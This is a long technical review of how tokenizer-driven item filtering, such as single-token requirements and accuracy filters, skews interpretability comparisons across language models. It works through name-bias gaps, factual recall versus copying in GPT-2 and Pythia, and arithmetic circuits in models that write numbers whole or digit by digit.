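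Nayeem and Rafiei then extended the test to eight models. Between 63 and 71 of the 100 held-out pairs were usable with each tokenizer. The usable pairs differed slightly between tokenizers, so the researchers repeated the analysis on the 47 pairs usable for every model. The table gives the gaps for two of the four tasks.

| Model | Fellowship, own pairs | Fellowship, same 47 | Medical care, own pairs | Medical care, same 47 |
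|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.271 | 0.318 | 0.984 | 1.134 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.029 | 0.033 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Ministral-3B | 0.016 | 0.018 | −0.033 | −0.066 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 0.421 | 0.464 | −0.216 | −0.214 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.238 | 0.976 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.115 | 0.108 | 0.013 | 0.012 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.151 | 0.157 | 0.040 | 0.028 |
| Phi-4 | 0.461 | 0.540 | 0.112 | 0.063 |

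On their own pairs, the models had a clearly positive gap in 20 of the 32 combinations of model and task, including seven of eight for the fellowship. On the shared pairs the count was 18, and the two that dropped out were small gaps for medical care, in Llama and Gemma-3-4B. The four clearly negative gaps stayed negative: medical care in Ministral and Aya, the job in Gemma-3-4B, and the loan in OLMo. The disagreement between models was therefore mostly real, not a result of testing them on different pairs. The test was fairly mild, though, because the 47 shared pairs are two-thirds to three-quarters of each model's own set.

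Other choices mattered more than the names. In the three-model experiment, Qwen3-4B had a gap of 0.170 for medical care and 0.154 for the loan. In the eight-model version, these became 0.984 and −0.070. That version used a later layer (30 instead of 18) and a new set of adjectives, because each adjective now had to be a single token in all eight models. The single-token requirement thus affected how the gap was measured as well as the items.

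The size and direction of the gap also depend on training, not just on how the tokenizer splits names. Qwen3-4B uses the same tokenizer before and after its final training stages, but its gap went from 0.002 to 0.326 for the fellowship and from 1.539 to −0.056 for medical care.

The study also does not show that splitting causes it. Nayeem and Rafiei could not observe how often each name appeared in a model's training text, and they make no causal claim. A name usually becomes a single token because it was common in the text used to build the tokenizer, so a model has probably also seen it more often in training. They did show that pushing a name's activations towards one end of a task's scale shifted the model's later choice between two candidates, in the expected direction for all 200 pairs in Qwen and Llama. This is evidence that the internal signal, whatever its cause, can affect decisions.

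### Separating the token from the word's frequency

*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of tokenization from the effect of frequency. Byte-pair encoding stops adding tokens at a preset vocabulary size, such as 32,000. The string that would have been token 32,001 is nearly as common as token 32,000, but the tokenizer splits it. Comparing strings just on either side of the cutoff, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, therefore comes close to a randomized experiment.

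The researchers trained their own tokenizers and let the merging continue past the cutoff, so that they knew which strings had narrowly missed out. They then trained small models in the style of Llama and measured the log-probability that each model gave to a string's characters, averaged over the places where the string occurs. For a split string this means multiplying the probabilities of its pieces. Around the cutoff they fitted:

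average log-probability = smooth function of rank + ψ × (1 if the string is in the vocabulary, 0 if not)

The smooth part accounts for the gradual decline in frequency, and ψ is the jump at the cutoff. A perfect model would assign the same probability to "hello" whether the tokenizer kept it whole or split it into "he" and "llo", so ψ would be zero.

In a model with 57 million non-embedding parameters, strings just inside the vocabulary had an average log-probability of −7.72 nats (natural-log units), and those just outside averaged −10.60. The difference, ψ, was 2.88 nats, so being a single token made a string about 17 times as probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the effect was around 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7. Predictions for whole strings also varied much less from one context to another.

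An untrained model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives each one a probability of about 1/32,000, so a string of two tokens starts out 32,000 times less likely than a string of one, a gap of 10.4 nats. The gap dropped sharply in the first 2,000 of the 50,000 training steps, as expected, but then slowly grew again while the model kept improving. It didn't shrink over training in the larger models either. The evidence is limited to English text and models with at most 850 million parameters, so the size of the gap in, for example, Llama-3.1 8B is unknown.

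Names that researchers keep because they are single tokens tend to be common, and models also predict them more easily and consistently than equally common names that the tokenizer splits. An accuracy filter with greedy scoring would favor the same names again, since a name with a higher probability is more likely to outrank "the". A study limited to single-token names therefore probably shows a model at its most fluent and consistent.

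The logit difference is less affected, because a boost that both names share cancels out. It does not fully cancel if it differs between names, and Lesci and colleagues estimated only an average. Their measure also covers all the contexts in which a string occurs, while in the indirect object task the model has to repeat a name it has just read. Once a model has produced "Kw" in a sentence about Kwame, "ame" is almost certain to follow, so the penalty for a split name may be much smaller in this task.

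### Are names interchangeable?

A defender of the usual practice can reply that this doesn't matter for the indirect object task, because the names are only placeholders. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) summarizes the algorithm that Wang and colleagues proposed in three steps: find the two names, detect which one is repeated, and predict the other. No step depends on who the people are. If the model works this way, the tokenizer removes names for reasons unrelated to the effect the researcher is measuring, and the remaining items give an unbiased estimate.

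The benchmark offers some support. Mueller and colleagues divided their names, places, objects and templates into non-overlapping groups, so that a circuit found with one group could be tested on the others. They scored each circuit by how far its behavior was from the full model's, with zero as a perfect match. One of the best methods scored between 0.01 and 0.03 in all four models on the public test items, and did equally well on a private test set with another group of names. Randomly chosen circuits scored around 0.7. They also confirmed, in GPT-2 small, that part of the signal about the repeated name concerns its position, which doesn't depend on its spelling.

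But all of those names were single tokens. The evidence shows that single-token names are largely interchangeable, at least for the overall circuit. It doesn't show whether a name split into several tokens, such as "Siobhan", could replace "Mary".

A model may not process multi-token names with the same circuit. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) defines the task with single-token names, and its description of the circuit relies on them. Some heads copy information about the repeated name to the position immediately after it. After "John", that position holds the next word of the sentence, but after the first piece of "Kwame" it holds the second piece of the name. The heads that detect a repetition could then respond to the first piece, the second or both, and the model has to copy two tokens in order instead of one. It might still follow the same three steps, but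 with other heads or with the same heads at different positions.

The simplest way to test the reply is to keep one model and one template and change only the names. If the names are interchangeable, the patching effect should hardly vary from name to name, and any variation should be unrelated to a name's frequency, its origin or its holders' gender. The wide spread of logit differences in the TransformerLens demo suggests that names may affect the strength of the effect, although eight prompts are too few to be sure.

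A second experiment would use only names that the tokenizer splits. If every name in a pair of prompts has two tokens, the prompts still have equal lengths. If the two possible answers also begin with different tokens, the logit difference between those first tokens is a usable score. Researchers could then patch each token separately and see whether the heads that matter for "Mary" and "John" also matter for "Priya" and "Kwame". If so, the single-token requirement is harmless for this task. Otherwise, a circuit found on single-token names describes only how the model handles those names, and two models could match perfectly on them while differing on split names.

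Running the task in Aya would show whether the names missing from Llama 3.1's results are unusual in themselves. Aya keeps nearly three times as many names whole as Llama does in the form that the task needs, so its results on names that Llama splits can be compared with its results on names that both models keep whole. This comparison would not show how Llama processes the names it splits. Splitting "Mary" into two tokens by force would be easier but less informative. As Lesci and colleagues point out, a model is trained on only one way of splitting a given word, so odd behavior might simply reflect an unfamiliar input.

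## Facts and counterfactuals in GPT-2 and Pythia

In the indirect object task, almost any name works, so researchers can pick names that suit several tokenizers at once. They have less choice with facts, because the answer to who developed the iPhone has to be "Apple", and the model has to know it. Studies of factual recall therefore often use only items whose answer is a single token and which the model answers correctly. In a 2024 comparison of GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, the researchers filtered the items separately for each model. Other researchers re-examined the work in 2025 and found that the two models' items contained quite different kinds of facts.

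### The original comparison

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studies what a model does when its prompt contradicts something it learned in training. One prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall the true answer, "Apple", or copy the false one, "Google". Ortu and colleagues treat recall and copying as two mechanisms that compete to determine the next token.

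The facts came from CounterFact, a dataset that gives each fact one true and one false answer. For each model, the researchers say they kept only facts whose answers were single tokens and which the model completed correctly when the prompt contained no false statement. They then drew 10,000 of the remaining facts at random.

The logit lens applies the model's final scoring step to its intermediate activations to show which parts of the network favor which answer. In GPT-2 small, it showed that a few attention heads in the later layers had the most influence. The heads that favored the true answer mostly did so by lowering the logit of the false one. Two of these heads accounted for about 70% of the network's total suppression of the false answer. Removing both cut the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

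An attention head gives each earlier token a weight, which determines how much that token contributes to the head's output. Ortu and colleagues then strengthened these heads by multiplying the weight on the false answer by five, in two heads of GPT-2 small and three heads of Pythia. The share of true answers rose from 4% to 50% in GPT-2 small and from 30% to 50% in Pythia. The researchers argued that similar results in two such different models made the finding stronger than one from GPT-2 alone.

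### Answers contained in the question

Many of the prompts contain the true answer. A prompt about the Honda Aviator, for example, names Honda twice before the model predicts the manufacturer. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) labeled an item "hinted" if its subject contained the true answer. GPT-2 small's set had 6,229 hinted and 3,771 unhinted items, while Pythia's had 2,855 hinted and 7,145 unhinted.

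They repeated the intervention on each part. In GPT-2 small, multiplying the weights by ten worked slightly better than multiplying by five. The model then gave the true answer on 71% of the hinted items but only 23% of the unhinted ones. It gave neither answer on 45% of the unhinted items. Pythia also did better on hinted items, but the gap was much smaller. The share of true answers on its unhinted items rose from about 30% to about 40%.

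The overall gains therefore overstate how much the intervention improves recall. Before the intervention, GPT-2 small gave the true answer on 412 of the 10,000 items in Campregher and colleagues' run. Even if all 412 were unhinted, the starting rate on unhinted items would have been only 11%, so the gain on those items was between 12 and 23 percentage points, compared with 49 points over the whole set. In Pythia, the gain was about 10 points on unhinted items, compared with the 20 points that Ortu and colleagues reported overall.

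A likely explanation is that the heads suppress copying. If they lower the logit of "Google" in a prompt about the Honda Aviator, the model can still copy "Honda" from the prompt. The iPhone prompt doesn't contain the correct answer, so the model has to recall it or produce something else.

Campregher and colleagues tested this by replacing the false statement in each prompt with the true one. If the heads suppressed only falsehoods, strengthening them should have made little difference. Instead, GPT-2 small gave the true answer less than 90% of the time when the heads were strengthened fivefold and less than 70% when they were strengthened tenfold. Pythia also fell below 70% at tenfold, often continuing with "the" or "also".

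Wiegman, Perotti and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, studied only GPT-2 and confirmed that the competition happens mainly in later layers and depends on a few specialized heads. However, they describe these heads as regulators that penalize copying a false answer and reward copying a true one, which is hard to reconcile with Campregher and colleagues' result. Hinted items may partly explain the disagreement, since suppressing one copied word can look like promoting the other.

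### How a change of items can look like a change of mechanism

The hinted items show how a filter can produce an apparent difference between models:

1. CounterFact contains facts that a model can answer by copying from the subject and facts that it has to remember.
2. A small model remembers fewer facts, so an accuracy filter leaves it with a larger share of the copyable ones.
3. The intervention works much better on copyable facts.
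4. Each model's average therefore depends on its mix of facts as well as on its heads.

GPT-2 small's rates of 71% on hinted items and 23% on the others average out to 53%, because 62% of its items are hinted. With Pythia's mix, which is 29% hinted, the same two rates would average 37%. If Pythia had worked exactly like GPT-2 small on each kind of item, this composition effect alone would have produced a 16-point gap, and a researcher would naturally have concluded that the larger model relies less on these heads.

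Both models reached about 50%, but GPT-2 small would have reached only about 37% on Pythia's mix of items, so the different mixes probably hid a difference of around 13 points between the models. This estimate assumes that the hinted items in the two sets are similar, and that the unhinted items are too. It also compares a tenfold increase in GPT-2 small with a fivefold increase in Pythia, although GPT-2 small's overall results were nearly the same for both increases.

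The mix of places and languages among the answers can also change which heads look important. Campregher and colleagues found that head 5 in layer 24 of Pythia favors the false answer when the answers are places and the true answer when they are languages. Its average effect on the difference between the two logits was only 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.78, so someone studying this dataset would probably dismiss the head as irrelevant. It would look like a copying head if the dataset had more places, and like a recall head if it had more languages.

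The similarity in meaning between the true and false answers also matters. When Ortu and colleagues sorted their items by this similarity, Pythia gave the true answer almost 45% of the time on the more similar pairs, compared with 30% overall. Two sets with equal numbers of hinted items could therefore still produce different results if their answer pairs differ in similarity.

### Filtering the items again

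In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) checked whether the items met the accuracy requirement that Ortu and colleagues had described, and found that many did not. GPT-2 small ranked the true answer first on only 5,179 of its 10,000 items, and Pythia on 9,137.

To correct this, they merged the two sets into one pool, added Llama 3.1 8B to the models, and filtered the pool again for each model. They kept an item only if the model answered correctly without the false statement and gave either the true or the false answer with it.

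| Model | Items in the original set | Items that pass the accuracy filter | Items after refiltering the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 10,000 | 5,179 | 6,098 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 10,000 | 9,137 | 10,697 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | none | 13,120 |

The main findings held, so the mislabeled items had not created the effect. Attention still contributed more to the competition than the other layers did, and a few heads still dominated in both original models. For GPT-2 small, the intervention raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%, close to the original increase from 4% to 50%.

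Even after refiltering, the models are not comparable, because each still has its own set of items and the larger models keep more items. The second test also removes items on which the model gives neither answer, so it selects items by the outcome the experiment measures.

Ortu and colleagues reported that early layers encode the true answer most strongly at the position of the subject. Dotsinski and colleagues saw this in GPT-2 small but found no support for it in Pythia, either in their own results or in the original ones. They then sorted GPT-2 small's original 10,000 items by topic. Over half belonged to "Autos and Vehicles" or "Computers and Electronics", where nearly every prompt is about which company makes a product, and the product's name usually begins with the company's name. In "Arts and Entertainment", where the prompts rarely contain the answer, neither answer was strong at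 the subject's position.

GPT-2 small and Pythia may therefore differ on this point mainly because GPT-2 small has more hinted items. However, Llama's true answers were also strongest elsewhere in the prompt, and according to that chart's caption, the items were GPT-2 small's. If the caption is right, two models gave different results on the same items, so the mix of items can't explain the difference. The logit lens might, since it is less reliable in early layers.

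The intervention also had less effect in Llama. Strengthening the two heads that most favored the true answer raised that answer's share only from 15% to 22%, as did switching off the head that most favored the false one. The mix of items probably doesn't fully explain this, because at GPT-2 small's rates even a set with no hinted items would reach 23%, and Llama's set almost certainly has some. Either more heads share this role in Llama or the logit lens did not identify the right ones.

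Results in GPT-2 small varied widely by topic. After the intervention, true answers outnumbered false ones in only three categories: the two large ones and "Internet and Telecom". Dotsinski and colleagues also tried MQuAKE, another collection of facts with 8,346 usable entries. GPT-2 small answered only about 500 correctly, and 228 were left after the second test. On this small set, the intervention helped even less in most categories.

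The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the mix of items. After the intervention, GPT-2 small's share of true answers was 46% with "Redefine" in the prompt and between 31% and 50% with other words in its place. Turning the second sentence into a question raised the share to 50% without any intervention. With the intervention it reached 94%, but that excludes the 1,403 of 4,329 items on which the model gave neither answer. The share was 64% with those items included.

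Campregher and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on the same 10,000 facts using different sentence structures. With the heads' weights increased fivefold, the share of true answers ranged from 29% to 77% depending on the structure. Even if models were tested on exactly the same facts, the comparison would therefore still depend on how the researchers phrased them.

### Which filter is responsible

Campregher and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 small has more hinted items because of the accuracy filter, since Pythia is larger and can recall harder facts. This is plausible, but the filter as described can't have produced GPT-2 small's set, because almost half of the items fail it. Ortu and colleagues probably selected for correct answers in some way, since GPT-2 small got 52% of these items right, compared with about 6% of MQuAKE, although the topics differ.

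It is also unclear how many of the 5,179 items that GPT-2 small answers correctly are hinted. The full set has 3,771 unhinted items, so at least 1,408 of the correct ones (27%) must be hinted, and all of them could be.

Random sampling is another reason the sets differ. At most 5,179 of GPT-2 small's 6,098 refiltered items can have come from its own original set, so at least 919 came only from Pythia's. GPT-2 small answers these correctly, yet they were missing from its set, probably because Ortu and colleagues drew only 10,000 items from a larger pool.

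The size of that pool is uncertain. Ortu and colleagues report 219,180, but the *Dataset Card for "counterfact-tracing"*, which describes an adapted version of CounterFact, lists only 21,919 facts. Since 219,180 is exactly ten times 21,918, it may be a count of prompts before filtering, in which case it doesn't show how many items passed.

The tokenizers could also have removed different facts. Pythia uses the tokenizer built for GPT-NeoX-20B, an earlier open model. According to *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), this tokenizer shares 36,938 of its roughly 50,000 tokens with GPT-2's. "Schwarzenegger" is one token for GPT-2 and five for GPT-NeoX-20B, while "adenocarcinoma" is six for GPT-2 and one for GPT-NeoX-20B. These examples suggest that GPT-2's tokenizer keeps more names from news and entertainment whole, while GPT-NeoX-20B's keeps more scientific terms whole.

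CounterFact's answers are mostly places, languages, organizations and people. Both tokenizers probably keep the most common answers, such as "Germany" and "Apple", as single tokens, so tokenization may account for less of the difference than the accuracy filter. Still, one split word can remove many items, because if a tokenizer splits a company's name, every fact about who makes that company's products fails the single-token requirement.

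Neither Ortu and colleagues nor the two 2025 studies that examined both models report how many facts each filter removed. The instructions for the official code, *comp mech*, explain how to run the experiments but not how the facts were selected, and the data that francescortu released as *comp-mech* consist of one finished file per model. The published information is therefore not enough to determine how much of the difference between the two sets is due to the tokenizer, the accuracy filter or random sampling.

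Even with complete records, the number of facts removed because of the tokenizer would depend on the order of the filters. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 facts, of which 800 have single-token answers, and the model gets 400 of those 800 right. If the researcher applies the single-token requirement first, it removes 200 facts and the accuracy filter removes another 400. Now suppose the researcher checks accuracy first, using a method that also works for longer answers, and the model gets 450 of the 1,000 right. The accuracy filter then removes 550 facts and the single-token requirement removes 50. Both orders leave the same 400 facts.

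Researchers usually have to apply the single-token requirement first, because their accuracy test checks only one token. This requirement also makes the accuracy test easier to pass, since models tend to predict single-token words more easily. If the requirement covers both answers, a fact is removed when its false answer splits into several tokens, even if the model predicts the true answer correctly.

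The effect of the single-token requirement would be easy to count by running both tokenizers on CounterFact's true and false answers, each with a leading space, and listing the facts that pass for both models, for one or for neither. Running the models on the facts that pass for both would then show how many the accuracy filter alone removes for each model.

### The case for requiring correct answers

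The accuracy filter makes sense because studying how recall competes with copying requires facts that the model can recall. If GPT-2 small can't recall that Apple developed the iPhone, a false statement that Google did has no recalled fact to compete with, and including such items would dilute the result.

However, a correct answer doesn't prove that the model recalled the fact. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined 1,209 CounterFact items that GPT-2 XL answers correctly and that earlier researchers had used to study recall. They judged that for 510 of these, the model probably relied on shortcuts, such as a word shared by the subject and the answer. Another check, based on how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page, suggested that the model was unlikely to have memorized 365 of the facts, some of which may be among the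 510.

Saynova and colleagues then sorted new items into exact recall, shortcuts and guesses, and ran causal tracing on each. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching in which the researcher corrupts the subject and restores one activation at a time. Earlier work had found that middle layers were especially important at the subject's last token, and had concluded that those layers store facts. Saynova and colleagues saw this pattern clearly only for exact recall. But when they mixed the three types in roughly equal parts, the pattern appeared in the average, even though about two-thirds of the items did not support it.

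A stricter filter would therefore make a study of recall more accurate. Saynova and colleagues count an item as exact recall only if the answer is correct and stays near the top of the model's predictions across at least five phrasings, the subject is well known, and there is no sign of a known shortcut. This leaves fewer facts, and the number depends heavily on the model: 191 for GPT-2 XL, 580 for Llama 2 7B and 601 for Llama 2 13B. Each set suits its own model, but comparing results between sets has the same problem as comparing GPT-2 small with Pythia.

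Researchers can reduce the problem by keeping the accuracy filter and reporting each type of item separately, as Campregher and colleagues did. Their split only requires searching for the answer in the text of the subject, but it misses subtler shortcuts, such as guessing from Astrid Lindgren's name that she was born in Sweden.

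## Numbers written as one token or digit by digit

Researchers who study names or facts can usually find some items that work with several tokenizers. This is harder with numbers, because a tokenizer tends to treat all numbers by the same rule. If it splits numbers into digits, every answer above 9 fails the single-token requirement, which leaves so few items that researchers may drop the whole model.

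### Two ways to write 578

*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) illustrates the two schemes with the sum 347 + 231 = 578. Llama 3 reads four tokens (347, +, 231 and =) and writes the answer as one token. Qwen 2 reads eight tokens, because each digit is separate, and writes the answer as three tokens, 5, then 7, then 8. According to the paper, Pythia and OLMo 2 also keep numbers whole, while Mistral and Gemma 2 split them into digits.

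In Llama 3, the logit difference can compare 578 with a wrong answer such as 573. In Qwen 2, the difference right after the equals sign is always zero for this pair, because both answers start with 5.

Baeumel and colleagues argue that the two schemes also give models different problems to learn. During training, a language model gets feedback on one token at a time. A model that writes a three-digit number as one token has to work out all three digits before it writes anything, and every wrong answer counts as equally wrong. A model that writes digit by digit gets feedback on each digit and can use the digits it has already written to work out the next. The odds of guessing the full answer are 1 in 1,000 under either scheme, but only the digit-by-digit feedback shows which digit was wrong.

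### One model left out of four

The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues includes about 75,000 addition and subtraction questions with numbers of up to two digits, such as "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" The researchers included only subtractions with positive results, to keep answers to a single token where possible. To measure accuracy in models that write numbers digit by digit, they let the model produce as many tokens as the right answer has digits and checked whether all of them matched. Their search for circuits requires single-token answers, but this accuracy measure does not.

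| Model | How it writes answers | Addition | Subtraction | Circuit results for arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | One token | 96% | 88% | Yes |
| Gemma-2 2B | Digit by digit | 65% | 43% | No |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Digit by digit | 37% | 29% | No |
| GPT-2 small | One token | 0% | 10% | No |

Mueller and colleagues explain in a footnote that they left out Gemma and Qwen because those models treat each digit as its own token. The footnote doesn't cover GPT-2, which meets the single-token requirement. They probably left it out because it gets nearly everything wrong, since they write elsewhere that a model should generally do a task well for an analysis of its mechanism to be meaningful.

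The tokenizer may not have been the deciding reason for excluding the other two models, Qwen and Gemma, from arithmetic. The benchmark also has no circuit results for Qwen on easy science questions, where its accuracy is 73%, or for Gemma on harder ones, where its accuracy is 59%. If low accuracy is why those results are missing, it would probably have ruled out Qwen for arithmetic as well, and perhaps Gemma.

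In Llama, one of the best methods found arithmetic circuits that behaved almost exactly like the full model. It scored 0.00 on the benchmark's measure of distance, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. But because only one model was left, this result is not evidence for or against a replication claim.

Keeping all the models would have meant removing most of the items. Of the 10,000 possible additions with numbers from 0 to 99, only 55 have a one-digit answer. More items would remain for subtraction, where 855 of the 4,950 pairs with a positive result (17%) have a one-digit answer. A shared item set is therefore possible for subtraction, but it would contain only problems like 92 − 88, in which the two numbers differ by less than 10.

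### Separating what a model reads from what it writes

An ordinary language model uses the same tokenizer for input and output, so researchers can't tell whether input or output tokenization causes a difference between models. Baeumel and colleagues trained small models from scratch and chose the input and output schemes separately. Some models used one token per digit for both, some used one token per number for both, and two further groups used one scheme for input and the other for output. Each model had 4 layers and about 3.4 million parameters, and learned to add two numbers whose sum was at most 999. The researchers trained 720 models, with ten random starting points for each combination of scheme and training settings.

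In the main experiment they reversed the digits, so that 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. The units then come first, so the model can work out each digit of the answer without knowing the later ones. They repeated the experiment in the normal order, where the first digit may depend on a carry. For example, in 347 + 285 = 632 the answer starts with 6 rather than 5 only because 4 + 8 in the tens column carries a one.

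The table gives average accuracy for the best trained models in each group, five with reversed digits and four in the normal order.

| Reads numbers as | Writes answers as | Reversed digits | Normal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 100% | 100% |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 99% | 100% |
| Digits | Whole numbers | 99% | 96% |
| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 85% | 90% |

With reversed digits, the two mixed groups did equally well, so these accuracies alone don't show that how a model writes numbers matters more than how it reads them. The course of training is better evidence, because models that wrote digit by digit learned reliably from nearly every starting point, however they read the numbers, while models that wrote each number as one token often did not. The accuracies with digits in normal order also fit this pattern.

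Differences of a few points mean little here. For models that both read and write each number as one token, reversing the digits only relabels the tokens, so the gap between 85% and 90% must come from chance or from which models the researchers selected.

Baeumel and colleagues then trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's activations, to predict each digit of the answer at the equals sign, before the model had written anything. Chance accuracy was about 10%. With reversed digits, the probes could read only the units digit in models that wrote one digit at a time, and the tens and hundreds stayed near chance. In models that wrote whole numbers, all three digits became readable by the last layer, though the simplest probes struggled with the units digit in models that also read whole numbers.

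Writing the digits in the normal order changed this, because a model must then compute any carry before it writes the first digit. The next table shows how often a probe at the last layer could decode the digits not yet written, in models that wrote numbers digit by digit.

| Reads numbers as | Second digit, reversed | Second digit, normal | Third digit, reversed | Third digit, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
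| Digits | 11% | 29% | 10% | 13% |
| Whole numbers | 12% | 69% | 18% | 56% |

Both groups worked out more of the later digits when the first digit depended on them, but the group that read whole numbers did this far more than the group that read digits. The paper concludes that a model's internal workings are largely independent of how it reads numbers, but these figures suggest that how it reads them matters a good deal in the normal order, the order real models encounter.

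The experiment covers only three-digit addition in tiny models, and Baeumel and colleagues say they can't predict how large the effect is in practice. Their argument also concerns training on one token at a time. Later training stages often reward whole solutions, and many models write out intermediate steps before answering. Either could change what a model computes at a given token. A probe may also fail to read a digit that the model holds in another form.

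Even so, the result points to a problem with comparing Llama and Qwen at the equals sign. At that point Llama must compute the whole answer, while Qwen must compute only the first digit, including any carry into it. A patch there could change all of Llama's answer but only one digit of Qwen's, even if both models add each column in the same way. Of the 120 articles Baeumel and colleagues surveyed, fewer than one in ten reported how their models tokenize numbers. They recommend that researchers report this and, where possible, compare models that use the same scheme.

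### Looking for the carry

Mueller and colleagues did test Gemma on addition in another part of their benchmark, where the goal is to find specific pieces of information inside a model. In this case, they looked for a signal that records whether to carry a one. Suppose a model reads 17 + 25, and a researcher replaces its carry signal with the signal from 30 + 47, where nothing carries. If the researcher has found the right signal, the model's answer should change from 42 to 32.

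At the best layer, the most successful methods produced the predicted answer 65% of the time in Llama and 44% of the time in Gemma. Mueller and colleagues describe Gemma's results as no better than chance and Llama's as showing only faint signs of success. They think the results probably differ because only Llama has single tokens for multi-digit numbers.

That may be right, but writing digit by digit still requires a carry. Gemma writes the 4 of 42 first, and that digit depends on the carry. In the small models of the previous experiment, later digits became readable in this same situation.

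The accuracy filter could also explain the difference, because this part of the benchmark keeps a pair only if the model answers both prompts correctly. If errors were independent, Llama, at 96% accuracy, would keep about 92% of its pairs, and Gemma, at 65%, would keep about 42%. The sums that Gemma gets right are probably easier and may involve fewer carries, so the two results could differ because of the items as well as the tokenizers.

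### Three digit circuits or one

*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) studied addition and subtraction in four full-size models. Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B had a single token for every number in the test, while Gemma 2 9B writes numbers digit by digit. Each model answered at least 98.5% of the questions correctly, so an accuracy filter would have removed almost no questions.

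The researchers looked for groups of neurons that each handle one column of a sum. They scored each neuron in the MLP layers, which process each position separately, by how well its activity distinguished the possible sums in one column. For example, 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 all have 7 + 1 in the units column, so a neuron that responds similarly to all three probably helps produce the units digit.

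They then patched one group of neurons at a time. If the main prompt is 347 + 231 = 578 and the activations come from 261 + 512 = 773, patching only the units neurons should give 573. In Llama 3 8B, these patches produced the predicted answer in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, the rates were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. The two models share a tokenizer and answered every test question correctly, so unequal item sets can't explain the drop. The "circuits" are also very large. In Llama 3 8B, an average of about 60% of the neurons in each relevant layer belonged to one of the three addition groups.

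The test included only sums in which all the numbers and answers had three digits, which made each a single token in Llama and OLMo, and no column produced a carry. Only about a third of additions with three-digit numbers and a three-digit answer have no carries. In a separate test on Llama 3 8B, the researchers patched the units neurons from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 carries a one, into 347 + 231. The model shifted mainly towards 572 and much less towards 582. The units group therefore seems to produce the units digit without passing on the carry, which some other part of the model must handle.

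In Gemma, by contrast, the hundreds group at the equals sign contained 70–90% of the neurons in each layer and lasted until the end of the network. A tens group was also large, but only in layers 28 to 31, and then shrank sharply. There was no units group. Patching the hundreds group raised the probability of the new hundreds digit by 87 to 92 percentage points. The researchers call this test somewhat trivial, since it replaces most of the neurons in those layers.

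These findings explain why two papers by overlapping teams describe the same work differently. The abstract of *Modular Arithmetic* reports that digit circuits exist whether a model writes digits or whole numbers, and Gemma does have at least one. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* reports three circuits in models that write whole numbers and one in models that write digits, leaving out the brief tens group, which the earlier paper suggests may check for a carry.

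Neither description settles whether Gemma has separate groups of neurons for the other two digits. The researchers looked only at the moment before Gemma writes its first digit, when it does not yet need the units digit. Gemma might have three groups that it uses in turn, or one group that produces whichever digit comes next. Distinguishing these possibilities would require repeating the search later in the answer, once after supplying the 5 of 578 and again after supplying the 57, and checking whether the same neurons are found. Until then, "three against one" describes only what the models do at the equals sign.

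Both *Modular Arithmetic* and the benchmark favored models with whole-number tokens and gave tokenization as the reason. Mueller and colleagues left out models that write digits because those models' answers didn't fit the method. *Modular Arithmetic*, by contrast, could study Gemma but concentrated on the other models because digit-by-digit processing is more surprising in a model that doesn't write digits. Each choice is reasonable, but together they mean that much of this evidence about addition comes from Llama.

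### Years that split in half

Comparing numbers raises the same difficulty as adding them. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a task that Hanna, Liu and Variengien devised for GPT-2 small in 2023. A prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" stops halfway through a year, and the model should continue with a two-digit number above 32. Hanna and colleagues found neurons in the MLP layers that lower the scores of earlier years and raise those of later ones.

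The prompt works only for years that the tokenizer splits into two halves, such as 17 and 32. If a tokenizer keeps a frequent year as a single token, the second half has no position of its own, and a researcher has to drop that year. The start year also can't be the first or last of its century, because an item needs both right and wrong answers, and no year starting with 17 comes before 1700 or after 1799.

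Every year fails as a test item in a model that writes numbers one digit at a time. Qwen, for example, predicts a single digit after "17". If the war began in 1732, any first digit from 4 to 9 is right and any from 0 to 2 is wrong, but a 3 could begin either 1735, which is right, or 1731, which is wrong. The years probably fail in Llama 3 too, even though it has tokens for two-digit numbers. It seems to group up to three digits together, so it would split 1745 into 174 and 5, and would rarely have seen 17 followed by 45 in training. The task therefore suits GPT-2 partly because of how its tokenizer happens to split years.

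The choice of years can also affect which parts of the model look important. Goodfire, an interpretability research company, approximated GPT-2 small's MLP layers with a large set of simpler units called features. It selected the most influential features using a single prompt with 1711 as the start year, then tested them on start years across the century. One feature had an effect only for start years from 1706 to 1714. Others promoted endings above roughly 12 or 15, which fits a start year of 1711 but not 1790. A prompt with 1760 as the start year would probably have led to a different selection. If a tokenizer removed a range of years, features specific to those years could go unnoticed.

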